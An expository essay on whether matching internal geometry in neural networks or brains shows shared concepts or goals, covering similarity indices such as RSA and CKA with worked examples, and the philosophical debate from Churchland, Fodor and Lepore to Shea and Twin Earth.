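# Can similar internal geometry show that two systems share concepts or goals?

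## What is compared, and what is claimed

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems internally arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. "Alignment" here does not imply shared values. The systems may be two AI models, a model and a human brain, or the brains of a person and a monkey. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than thirty researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, traces the underlying question to John Locke, who considered whether one could ever find out that two people experience colours differently. Researchers today study a more measurable question by giving both systems the same inputs, recording their internal responses, and scoring how well the two patterns match. They disagree about whether a high score reveals anything about the systems' concepts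 or goals, largely because they disagree about what the score measures.

### Activation vectors and their geometry

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each with many simple units. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph of a dog, every unit in a layer produces a number. The list of those numbers is the layer's activation vector for that photograph. Electrodes in a brain yield the same kind of list, with one number for each recorded neuron. A list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three gives a point in a room. For a layer with 4,000 units, the list gives a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Nobody can draw that space, but the distance between two points is calculated as it is on paper, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

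Comparing two systems number by number rarely makes sense, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary, layers differ in width, and no unit in a language model corresponds naturally to a given neuron in the visual cortex. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, therefore characterise each system by a table of distances between its responses to different inputs. The pattern in that table is the system's representational geometry. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that this geometry shows which distinctions between inputs the system emphasises and which it downplays. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens the procedure to comparing two cities. Madison, Wisconsin, covers far less land than São Paulo, but that does not settle whether their layouts differ.

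### Five similarity indices

A similarity index turns the comparison into one number. X is the table of the first system's activation vectors, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Y is the corresponding table for the second system, with the same inputs in the same order. Researchers usually centre both tables first by subtracting each unit's average from its column. Below, ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns.

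Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two systems' tables of distances:

RSA = corr( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), over all pairs of inputs i < j

The distance d can be defined in different ways. The inventors of RSA compared activation vectors by their correlation and suggested Euclidean distance as an alternative, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). The definition matters because rotating the activation vectors leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change correlations.

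Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from dot products between activation vectors, which are large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. For centred tables its simplest version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

CKA gives a value between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it geometrically as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each made by writing out one system's centred table of dot products as one long vector.

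The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each system, N(xᵢ) and N(yᵢ), and count the overlap:

score = average over i of |N(xᵢ) ∩ N(yᵢ)| / k

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prefer this score to CKA partly because the exact similarity of unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But the score does not constrain the distances themselves, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out. An item could move ten times further from all the others without changing any item's list of neighbours.

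Procrustes distance lays one cloud of points over the other as well as rotation and reflection allow, and measures the remaining gap, so that 0 is a perfect match:

distance = minimum over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖, where Q is any rotation or reflection

A linear mapping is more permissive. It predicts each unit of the second system from a weighted sum of the first system's units and reports the share of variation that the best weights W explain:

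R² = 1 − minimum over W of ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

An index is invariant to a change in the activation vectors if the change leaves its score the same. The five indices differ in this respect:

| Index | Ignores rotation | Ignores reflection | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
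| Mutual nearest neighbours | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | only after scaling both tables to the same size | no |
| Linear mapping | yes | yes | yes | for the predicting system only |

Each entry reflects a choice about which differences to ignore. Ignoring rotation and reflection is easy to defend, since the order of the units means nothing and every reordering is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. Ignoring every invertible linear map, as in the last column, is more contentious. Such a map can stretch some directions and squash others, and the argument for ignoring it is that the network's next layer could undo it by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to such stretching. More seriously, they prove that an index that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish any two representations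 in which the activation vectors for the inputs are linearly independent, as they can be once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. But stricter indices have the opposite fault of counting too many differences. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that raw RSA and CKA scores shift when a network contains duplicate units or scales its units unequally, even where the networks match exactly by the paper's own standard of alignment.

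### A worked example

Suppose that three small networks receive the same three inputs. Network A has two units, B has three and C has two.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| wolf | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (10, 0) |
| car | (4, 3) | (6, 0, 8) | (0, 1) |
| distance dog–wolf | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| distance dog–car | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| distance wolf–car | 4.24 | 8.49 | 10.05 |

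No unit in B produces the same numbers as a unit in A, but every distance in B is exactly twice the corresponding distance in A, so the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. The distances double because B's third unit is A's first unit doubled, B's first is A's second doubled, and B's second unit always outputs zero.

Network C is a linear recoding of A: its first unit equals ten times A's first minus 40/3 times A's second, and its second is a third of A's second. The recoding puts the dog next to the car and sends the wolf far away. The indices then disagree:

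| Index | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Procrustes distance, both tables centred and scaled to size 1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Linear mapping from A | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the scaling step, the Procrustes distance between A and B would be 3.8, because doubling would count as a difference. The neighbour score here uses plain distances. Huh and colleagues first scale every activation vector to length 1, which is impossible here because the vector for dog is at the origin and has length 0.

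The perfect linear mapping from A to C is weak evidence that they are similar, because with only three inputs and centred data, A's two units can fit any values. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of inputs, but they also use layers with thousands of units, so the same problem can arise.

### Five claims a match might support

People draw at least five conclusions from a match like the one between A and B. From weakest to strongest, these are that the two systems share a geometry, recoverable information, content, a use for that content, or a goal.

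Arithmetic alone can check the claim that two systems have the same geometry, once the index and the inputs are specified. The result covers only those inputs, so the distances among dog, wolf and car don't show where A and B would place a fox. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rise in one index does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry. Network C illustrates the same point with the opposite case.

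Same recoverable information is a claim about what could be decoded from the activation vectors. The simplest decoder is linear, which means it takes a weighted sum of the units. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* holds that the full distance table captures the information available to any such decoder. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) make the link between geometry and decoding exact for CKA. They define a task as a target number for each input. For each task, they find the weights that best decode the target from each system, with a penalty on large weights, and compare the two decoders' outputs. Averaging that agreement over tasks with uncorrelated targets of equal variance, and normalising, gives linear CKA.

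This explains the low score for A and C. In A the car lies far from both animals, so a readout with small weights mostly separates the car from the rest, while in C it mostly separates the wolf from the rest. If the weights can grow freely, the same readouts can be obtained from both networks. An average can also hide a single task on which two systems disagree badly, so Harvey and colleagues also derive a worst-case score. This is the smallest eigenvalue of ½(KL + LK), where K and L are the two systems' normalised tables of dot products.

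What counts as the same information thus depends on the reader. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build this into the definition. Let V be the set of predictors a reader may use. The information about a task T that is usable from a representation Z is

I(Z → T) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

where H(T) is the lowest prediction error (cross-entropy) that any predictor in V achieves without seeing Z, and H(T | Z) is the lowest error with Z in hand. Two representations match for the task if neither adds anything usable to the other. A and C differ for a reader restricted to rotations and match for one who may use any linear map. If two representations carry the same information about the input itself, they match for every task that is a function of the input. The converse fails, because two models can each keep what a task requires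 and discard different details. So the ordering of the five claims reflects how much they assert about the systems, and a higher one does not always entail those below it: A and C share linearly recoverable information without sharing a geometry.

A decoder cannot establish that two internal states have the same content. A state's content is what the state is about, and the state can be right or wrong about it. Suppose that a husky and a wolf both produce the same state in a network. If the state is about dogs, the network has made a mistake with the wolf, but if it is about dog-shaped animals, there is no mistake. The activation vectors are identical in either case. Philosophers disagree about what determines a state's content. Candidates include causal history, biological or training function, and relations to other states.

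On a working account, a system has the concept DOG if it has a reusable internal state that is about dogs and plays a suitable functional role, meaning that it has the right causes and effects and combines with other states. Dogs, barks and the word "dog" tend to cause this state. It helps form thoughts such as "a brown dog" or "no dog here", and it supports conclusions, such as that something is an animal. A system can have the concept to a degree, because it may do some of these things and not others.

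Machine-learning researchers often use "concept" in a less demanding sense. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) use it for the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They distinguish translation, where one system's activation vectors can be converted into the other's, from concept consistency, where the dictionary items themselves correspond one to one. In their experiments, successful translation did not reliably bring concept consistency. They also showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model and asked which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times higher for feature pairs with high alignment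 scores than for pairs with low ones. This supports the score as a measure of correspondence that people can see, but it does not show that either model has the concept DOG.

Same use concerns what the rest of the system does with a representation. The readout is the part that turns a representation into further processing or action. Networks A and B could each control a door, with A's readout opening it for dogs and B's only for wolves, and their similarity scores would still be perfect. Klabunde and colleagues note more generally that similar representations can yield different outputs and that dissimilar ones can yield similar outputs. Almudévar and Ortega's basic definition of "functional similarity" compares what ideal readouts could extract, so two systems can be functionally similar in this sense while their actual readouts do opposite things. Sucholutsky and colleagues consider whether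 similar representations lead to similar behaviour one of the central questions of the field.

As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about across varied circumstances. A robot has the goal of keeping dogs off a lawn if its choices tend to keep the lawn free of dogs when someone leaves the gate open, the dog is an unfamiliar breed, and a parked car blocks the usual route. A single successful chase would be weak evidence of that goal. One can model the goal as a ranking of outcomes, with the empty lawn above the lawn with a dog on it. Two systems share a goal to the extent that their rankings agree. Another robot might have the same activation vectors for dogs, lawns and gates but rank the two outcomes the other way round.

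### How researchers move from one claim to the next

Much of the literature moves from one of these claims to another without saying so. The step can be small, as when *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* describes overlap between two geometries as "shared information". *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) goes further, proposing to measure the distance between each pair of people's representations of each concept and to use it to judge how far they share that concept. One could then ask whether concepts of natural kinds are more widely shared than social ones. The measurement would be informative either way, but treating distance as conceptual difference is an assumption. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) calls this type of assumption a linking hypothesis, and cautions that the chosen metric is not guaranteed in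 advance to track psychologically meaningful structure.

The best-known example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues cite rising similarity scores among trained models to propose that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". In their formal argument, this shared model is a table of how much more often pairs of events occur together than chance would predict, and the derivation assumes an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. The formal argument is therefore about information. Elsewhere they infer that language models would gain "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without any paired images and text. Grounding concerns what internal states are about, so this inference is about content, and it needs a premise about how content arises that cannot be drawn from the similarity scores.

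*Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, extends the argument to value alignment, the aim of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. It says that "representational alignment is a pre-requisite" for value alignment. Taken literally, this means that a system cannot have aligned values without aligned representations, which is plausible, since a system that cannot tell a person from a mannequin will have trouble protecting people. But it does not follow that a system with aligned representations has aligned values, just as a burglar needs an accurate plan of the house as much as the owner does. The paper also makes a causal claim, that representational alignment "drives key downstream properties", including value alignment. If so, making a model's representations more human-like should tend to make its values more human-like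 too. Testing this requires experiments that vary the representations and measure the effect on values, and the paper cites one such study, by Wynn and colleagues, among its case studies.

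## The debate over whether position in activation space fixes meaning

The dispute over whether matching geometry means matching content began in the late 1980s, when the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region of activation space, a space with one axis for each unit's activation. On his view, the closer together two representations lie in this space, the more similar their meanings are. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view state-space semantics and spent much of the 1990s attacking it.

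*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes one of Churchland's standard examples, a face-recognition network built by the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell. Cottrell trained it on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs of scenes without faces. In the activation space of its hidden layer, the layer between input and output, faces came to occupy one region and scenes without faces came to occupy another. The face region divided into male and female parts, and each of these divided into smaller regions for individual people. The average of the points in a region is its prototype, the most typical case. A point midway between the male and female prototypes corresponds to a face of ambiguous gender.

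Some psychological evidence supported the proposal. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that closeness in a space would explain why different people largely agree about which things are similar, why people recognise a word faster just after a related one, and why typical members of a category have a special status when people classify things.

### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

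Fodor and Lepore raised their main objection in a 1992 book on holism. Distance is defined only between points in the same space. Your brain and mine differ in their neurons and connections, so there is no distance between your point for dogs and mine until someone explains what makes our two spaces the same. They argued that two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. But then Churchland must explain what makes two axes stand for the same property, which is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

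The old problem arises because people who share a word rarely share all their beliefs about the thing it names. To say that they mean the same thing by it, we must separate the beliefs that are part of the word's meaning from those that are only further information. For example, being unmarried seems to be part of the meaning of "bachelor", but eating a lot of pasta does not. Philosophers call this the analytic–synthetic distinction, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can draw it in a principled way. Without it, every belief seems to count toward meaning, and the content of each thought then depends on the content of all the thinker's other thoughts, a view called holism. Fodor and Lepore found holism intolerable because two people would almost never share a thought, which would make communication and psychological explanation impossible.

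Churchland's early work was open to the objection because it treated the axes as meaningful. In one of his colour diagrams, each axis represented a range of wavelengths, and a colour's identity depended on its position along each axis. On this view, two networks with different numbers of units cannot share any concepts.

### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell answered that comparing two spaces doesn't require knowing what their axes mean. They agreed that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations in the same space, but argued that these relations can be compared across spaces. If closeness captures content, they reasoned, then points in two spaces represent the same thing "just in case they conform to the same set of distance relations". They used Euclidean distances in a method that neuroscientists named RSA ten years later.

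They tested it on networks that named colours. The data were 627 measurements of light from coloured samples, each of them red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Every network had five output units, one for each colour name. The input came in four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sensory systems of four species:

| Encoding | Input units | How a sample reaches the network |
|---|---|---|
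| Real | 12 | light intensity at 12 wavelengths, each scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | the same 12 intensities, each as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | the same 12 intensities, each as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | the sample's serial number, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit |

For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting each from different random weights. They used 523 of the samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. They ran all the samples through the trained networks and compared the hidden layers. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between those three and the sequential encoding.

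A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a fuller version of the real encoding and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, while those with three to ten had nearly the same geometry, with an average correlation of 0.934 within each encoding. Distances in the hidden layers correlated with distances between the inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers had not simply copied their inputs. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had found "a robust criterion of content similarity" of the kind Fodor and Lepore had demanded. They published a longer version in 2000, and Townsend later repeated all the experiments with consistent results.

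The experiments refute the claim that spaces with different numbers of dimensions cannot be compared. They are weaker evidence that creatures with different senses converge on the same concepts. Before any training, the real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was very different from the others, and even it carried some information about colour, because the database listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. In the second experiment, networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential encoding correlated at only about 0.3, although both had learned the same five colour names. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause.

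### How much of the match came from the labels

All these networks learned from the same answers, and a shared set of answers can produce a high score by itself. Suppose that two networks each squeeze every colour category into a single point, and that they place the five points in completely unrelated arrangements. Every pair of samples with the same label then has a distance of zero in both networks, and every other pair has some larger distance. The expected correlation is

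r = p / (p + s²)

where p is the share of pairs with the same label, and s is the standard deviation of the distances between categories divided by their mean. Five categories of equal size make p about 0.2. If the distances between categories vary by 20 percent around their mean, r is 0.83. So two networks that agree on nothing except which samples go together would still look very similar.

Townsend found something close to this in networks that identified people from photographs. One set of photographs showed ten people and the other fifteen. For each set, Townsend trained 105 networks with between 5 and 25 hidden units, and compared them both by Laakso and Cottrell's method and by the distances between category averages alone:

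| What the comparison covers | Ten people | Fifteen people |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| The average point for each person | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The small networks agreed on which photographs showed the same person, but hardly at all on which people resembled each other. Larger networks, with 80 hidden units, did agree on these resemblances, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82.

Townsend also trained colour networks on the same 627 samples with different labels. Some learned the five colour names, some eight levels of lightness, and others seven levels of saturation. Correlations between networks with the same labels ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.17 between colour names and lightness, 0.33 between lightness and saturation, and 0.57 between colour names and saturation. Since the inputs were identical, the labels explain a large part of the original result.

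The labels do not explain all of the similarity between the networks. The average points for the five colours also had matching arrangements, with a correlation of 0.92, and the networks cannot have learned this from the labels. Each colour name had its own output unit, so the labels treated every pair of colours as equally different. The arrangement probably came from the light itself, since the arrangement of the five averages in the hidden layer correlated at 0.76 with their arrangement in the input. Churchland can fairly cite this as evidence that networks pick up real similarities among colours. But whether networks pick up real similarities depends on the domain and the network, as the small face networks show.

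### Churchland's revised theory

In a 1998 paper, Churchland adopted the method and called it a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. He also changed his theory. A point's content now depended on its position relative to the other contentful points in the space, and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment, and no longer on its position along the axes. He imagined two networks that recognise the faces of four families. If one joins up the four prototypes in each network, the result is a solid figure, and the networks have similar concepts if the two figures have similar shapes. Townsend gives Churchland's formula for comparing them:

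similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network and A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other. The formula is sensitive to uniform scaling. If every distance in the second network is double its counterpart in the first, the score is 0.67, whereas the correlation of distances would be 1. Townsend's comparisons confirm that the two measures can disagree. The choice between them matters philosophically because a theory that equates similarity of meaning with similarity of shape has to specify which differences in shape count. Neuroscientists have not settled this either. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and treats what it means for two neural systems to be alike as an open question.

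### Whether similarity can do the work of sameness

*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) is the fullest reply to Churchland's paper. In the first half, Fodor and Lepore set Laakso and Cottrell aside and ask what use a measure of similar content would be. They list four jobs for a theory of meaning and argue that similarity fails at each.

A theory of meaning should give the conditions under which a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" expressed only something similar to being dead, the sentence might be true while Nixon was comatose on his deathbed, and the theory would give the wrong truth condition. Settling for rough truth does not solve the problem, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats.

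The theory should also explain how the meanings of phrases depend on the meanings of their words. "Brown" has to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" as to "brown cat", and similarity can't guarantee this because it doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. The meaning of "cat" resembles part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence's meaning resembles part of the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the explosion sentence resembles a cat. Translation has the same difficulty, because a finite manual for a language with infinitely many sentences must build translations of sentences from translations of words.

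The fourth job is to explain actions by beliefs and desires. If someone wants something and believes that only a certain action will get it, they will, other things being equal, try to perform that action. This explanation works only if the desire and the belief are about the same thing. Zircons look like diamonds, but learning how to get a zircon won't satisfy someone who wants a diamond. Similarly, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look much like one without a tiger, and a large part of a mind's function is to notice such differences.

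These arguments are effective against replacing "same" with "similar" everywhere in semantics, but Churchland does not need to do that. A person reasoning about diamonds has only one activation space, so the desire and the belief can involve literally the same region of it. The same is true of "brown" in a single speaker's phrases. This sameness within a system is compatible with mere similarity between systems. The generalisation that anyone who wants a diamond and knows where to get one will tend to go there becomes approximate, because it covers different people. It would hold for people whose concepts are close enough, and fail where the remaining difference affects the choice.

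The chain from cats to explosions also switches halfway from comparing things as felines to comparing them as dangers. Such a switch is harder in a space with fixed distances. If a cat is within one unit of a leopard and the leopard is within one unit of a lynx, the cat is at most two units from the lynx. Drift can still be large between systems. If network A correlates at 0.8 with network B, and B at 0.8 with C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28. A group of systems that each resemble their neighbours may therefore contain pairs with little in common.

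Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to reply that his theory was meant to explain different things, and they dismissed this reply because nobody could list those things. Laakso and Cottrell had already listed some: judgements of similarity, faster recognition of related words, and the effects of typicality. These are matters of degree, so graded similarity suits them better than sameness does, and it is enough for part of psychology. But it does not determine which thing in the world a thought is about, and the argument from truth conditions requires an account of meaning to do that.

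### Neural dimensions and semantic dimensions

In the second half of the 1999 paper, Fodor and Lepore respond directly to Laakso and Cottrell's measure. They had asked how people whose spaces differ in their semantic dimensions could have similar concepts. A semantic dimension stands for a property, such as hardness or the width of a nose. They point out that Churchland's answer concerns networks that differ in their neural dimensions, each of which is the activity of one neuron. A way of matching brain states across brains of different sizes would match contents only if similar brain states always had similar contents, and Churchland gives no argument for that. Physicalism does not supply one, because it implies that states of exactly the same physical kind have the same content but implies nothing about states that merely correspond under some mapping between two different brains.

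This is their best point, and it applies to the original experiments too. Laakso and Cottrell derived their criterion from the assumption that closeness in activation space captures content. They showed how to extend that assumption from one space to two, which answers the 1992 question about when two spaces are the same, but they did not show that the assumption is true.

Fodor and Lepore then try to show that it is false. Suppose one person's concept ROCK is a position on three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight. A second person gives rocks the same values on those dimensions, but also has a dimension for animacy and believes that rocks are much more animate than turtles. The second person's space contains the first's, yet the two surely do not have similar concepts of rocks.

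The example counts against a theory that compares only the shared part of the two spaces. Fodor and Lepore read Churchland as proposing such a theory, although he wrote of a subspace "of some orientation or other", which need not line up with anyone's axes. The example does not count against correlating distances across the whole of each space, because the odd belief changes those distances. Suppose the first person places a rock at (9, 9), a brick at (8, 9) and a turtle at (7, 3) for hardness and weight. The second person adds an animacy value of 10 for the rock, 0 for the brick and 5 for the turtle.

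| Distance | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| rock–brick | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| rock–turtle | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| brick–turtle | 6.1 | 7.9 |

The two sets of distances correlate at −0.99, so Laakso and Cottrell's method would detect the difference that Fodor and Lepore say it must miss, provided the test includes items that reveal it. A test on rocks and bricks of various sizes might not detect it.

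Another of their examples is harder to answer. In it, a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee is built into a larger brain with its internal connections intact. The same pattern of activity can still occur, but it need not cause flight, or anything at all, because its effects depend on which neurons the group now connects to. Comparing the patterns alone cannot reveal this, just as it cannot reveal whether two networks with identical geometry open a door for different animals.

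They also ask where content comes from. Churchland's revised theory includes causal relations to the environment. If causal relations to red things can make a state represent red, causal relations to dogs could make another state represent dogs, and the state's position in the space would not be needed to explain what it represents. Laakso and Cottrell's method raises the same question, since it pairs points in two networks by the sample that caused them both, so the correspondence between the two spaces comes from outside them.

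### Collateral information and clusters

Correlating two systems' internal distances gives a single number that does not separate differences of concept from differences of belief. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore ask how much two people can differ in this way and still have similar concepts of Nebraska. Philosophers call such beliefs collateral information, meaning things a person happens to believe about Nebraska that may be no part of the concept. The difference over Guadalajara would lower the correlation slightly, and a disagreement about whether Nebraska is a place would lower it in the same way.

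The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón used this to object to Laakso and Cottrell. Networks that learn from different samples, or from the same samples in a different order, will almost certainly arrange their points differently, so states with the same content could fail the test. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, argues further that the measure permits more than one translation between the same two networks. This could happen if the figure is symmetrical. For example, if four prototypes form a square, there are eight ways to lay it on another square. Churchland expected real figures to be irregular enough to fit in only one way. Pairing the points by their stimuli would also leave only one translation, but it would again rely on something outside the geometry.

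One can keep the geometry and drop the holism by giving the geometry a smaller role. *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea 2007) proposes a way to identify the vehicles of content, the physical items that carry it. An earlier version of the argument, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003), identifies these vehicles with clusters of points in a hidden layer. Trained networks often classify new inputs correctly, and the new inputs often fall into clusters that formed during training. Shea argues that this would be a mystery unless the inputs in a cluster shared a property that the network was tracking. On this account, the cluster represents that property if the property is relevant to the network's task and distinguishes the cluster from the others. The account allows for error because a new input can fall into a cluster without having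 the property.

On this theory, the distances between points determine which points form a cluster, but the arrangement of the clusters isn't part of their meaning. Two clusters in different networks have the same content if they represent the same property, however far each is from its neighbours. People with different beliefs can therefore share content, which Fodor and Lepore thought state-space semantics could not allow. Shea treats a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient but not necessary for shared content, and as sufficient only when the networks give the same outputs to the same samples.

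Shea's and Churchland's accounts lead to different conclusions about Townsend's small face networks. The networks identified the same people, with 91 to 99 percent accuracy on photographs held back from training, but arranged those people in unrelated ways. On Shea's account, clusters for the same person in two such networks can have the same content, but on Churchland's 1998 account the networks should have different concepts, because people who are close together in one need not be close together in the other. More measurements of the distances would not settle this, because both sides accept the measurements and disagree about whether a concept's relations to other concepts are part of its content.

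The restriction to networks with the same outputs also matters. Shea retells a well-known story about a network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed on a new batch. The photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the light. On the original photographs, a tank detector and a morning-light detector could have the same two clusters and a perfect similarity score. New photographs would show that the two networks track different things. But we can call the network's answers mistakes only if we already know that its output was supposed to be about tanks. In Shea's theory, the output is supposed to be about tanks because the people who trained the network intended it to be.

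## What theories of content say about matching geometry

In Shea's account of the tank detector, what the network represents depends partly on what its trainers intended, which comparing activation vectors cannot reveal. Other philosophers tie content to other facts, such as the role a state plays in thinking, what causes it, or its resemblance to what it represents. The question for each theory is whether identical geometry would guarantee identical content, be required for it, or only be evidence of it.

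Suppose an engineer trains a hidden layer on photographs of animals, copies it into two networks, and then trains a separate readout for each network without changing the hidden layer. One network, the pet network, learns to pick out animals that people keep at home, and the other, the prey network, learns to pick out those that people hunt for food.

| Animal | First unit | Second unit | Pet network's output | Prey network's output |
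|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| cat | 2 | 4 | yes | no |
| rabbit | 4 | 3 | yes | yes |
| pheasant | 4 | 1 | no | yes |
| deer | 5 | 1 | no | yes |

The pet network outputs yes when the second unit is above 2, and the prey network does so when the first unit is above 3. Every similarity index gives the two hidden layers a perfect score, because they are copies of one layer. Four families of theory give different verdicts on what they share:

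| Theory | What determines a state's content | Does identical geometry guarantee identical content? | Does identical content require identical geometry? | Do the two networks' deer states have the same content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional role | its causes and effects, and how it combines with other states | no | only where distances affect the role | in part |
| Causal or informational | what causes it, or what it carries information about | no | no | yes |
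| Teleosemantic | what it has the function of indicating or guiding | no | no | no, if the readouts' training settles the function |
| Structural resemblance, simplest version | whatever shares its structure | yes | yes | yes |

### Functional-role theories

Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, holds that a concept's content depends on its role in perception, inference, and the practical reasoning that leads to action. The deer state has the same causes in both networks, but it produces the output "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Its role therefore differs between the networks, so a perfect similarity score does not guarantee the same content.

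How much the contents of the two deer states differ depends on which parts of a state's role determine its content. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls this the crucial question for the theory, and it is the problem of collateral information again. Block expects that, without a principled line between a word's meaning and further beliefs, a scientific theory will replace "same meaning" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. On that view, the two deer states would have similar contents.

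Representational geometry is an incomplete measure of similarity in functional role, because distances leave out much of that role. One of Block's examples is the arrow in the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" partly because the sentence tends to produce "Felix is an animal" when combined with "Felix is a cat", and "Felix is not a cat" when combined with "Felix is not an animal". Distances don't capture the direction of these inferences. Nobody should infer that Felix is a cat from the fact that he is an animal, yet the distance between "cat" and "animal" is the same both ways.

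Distances can also differ without affecting the role. Block compares a conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining but not whether herring amuse penguins. Similarly, if nothing downstream responds to how far the deer point lies from the dog point, that distance is not part of the conceptual role. It is part of the role if it affects something else, such as the system's judgements of similarity. Functional-role theories therefore do not in general require identical geometry. Whether very different arrangements can carry the same role in practice is a further question, which philosophers discuss as multiple realizability.

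### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam devised a thought experiment in the 1970s to show that a person's internal states do not settle what the person is thinking about. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the stuff in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. An Earthling and a physical duplicate on Twin Earth both think "water is wet". Putnam concluded that the Earthling's thought is about H₂O and the twin's is about XYZ. (Both bodies would really contain different liquids, but the philosophers ignore this.)

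The twins in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment have the same brain geometry, readouts and behaviour. A copy of the pet network could be in a similar position on a planet where an unrelated species looks exactly like our rabbits. If Putnam is right, comparing only the insides of two systems cannot guarantee that their states are about the same things.

Block accepts this and divides meaning into two factors. The internal factor is the conceptual role inside the body, and the external factor connects internal states to what they refer to. To support the internal factor, Block imagines that he and his twin each notice that their trousers are on fire and jump into a nearby pool. Their thoughts refer to different liquids, but something the thoughts share explains why both jump. He also imagines a tour bus with half its passengers from each planet. If psychologists classified thoughts only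 by what they refer to, they would find that the Earthlings want to drink water and the others do not, although nothing in the passengers' genes or sensory histories corresponds to this difference.

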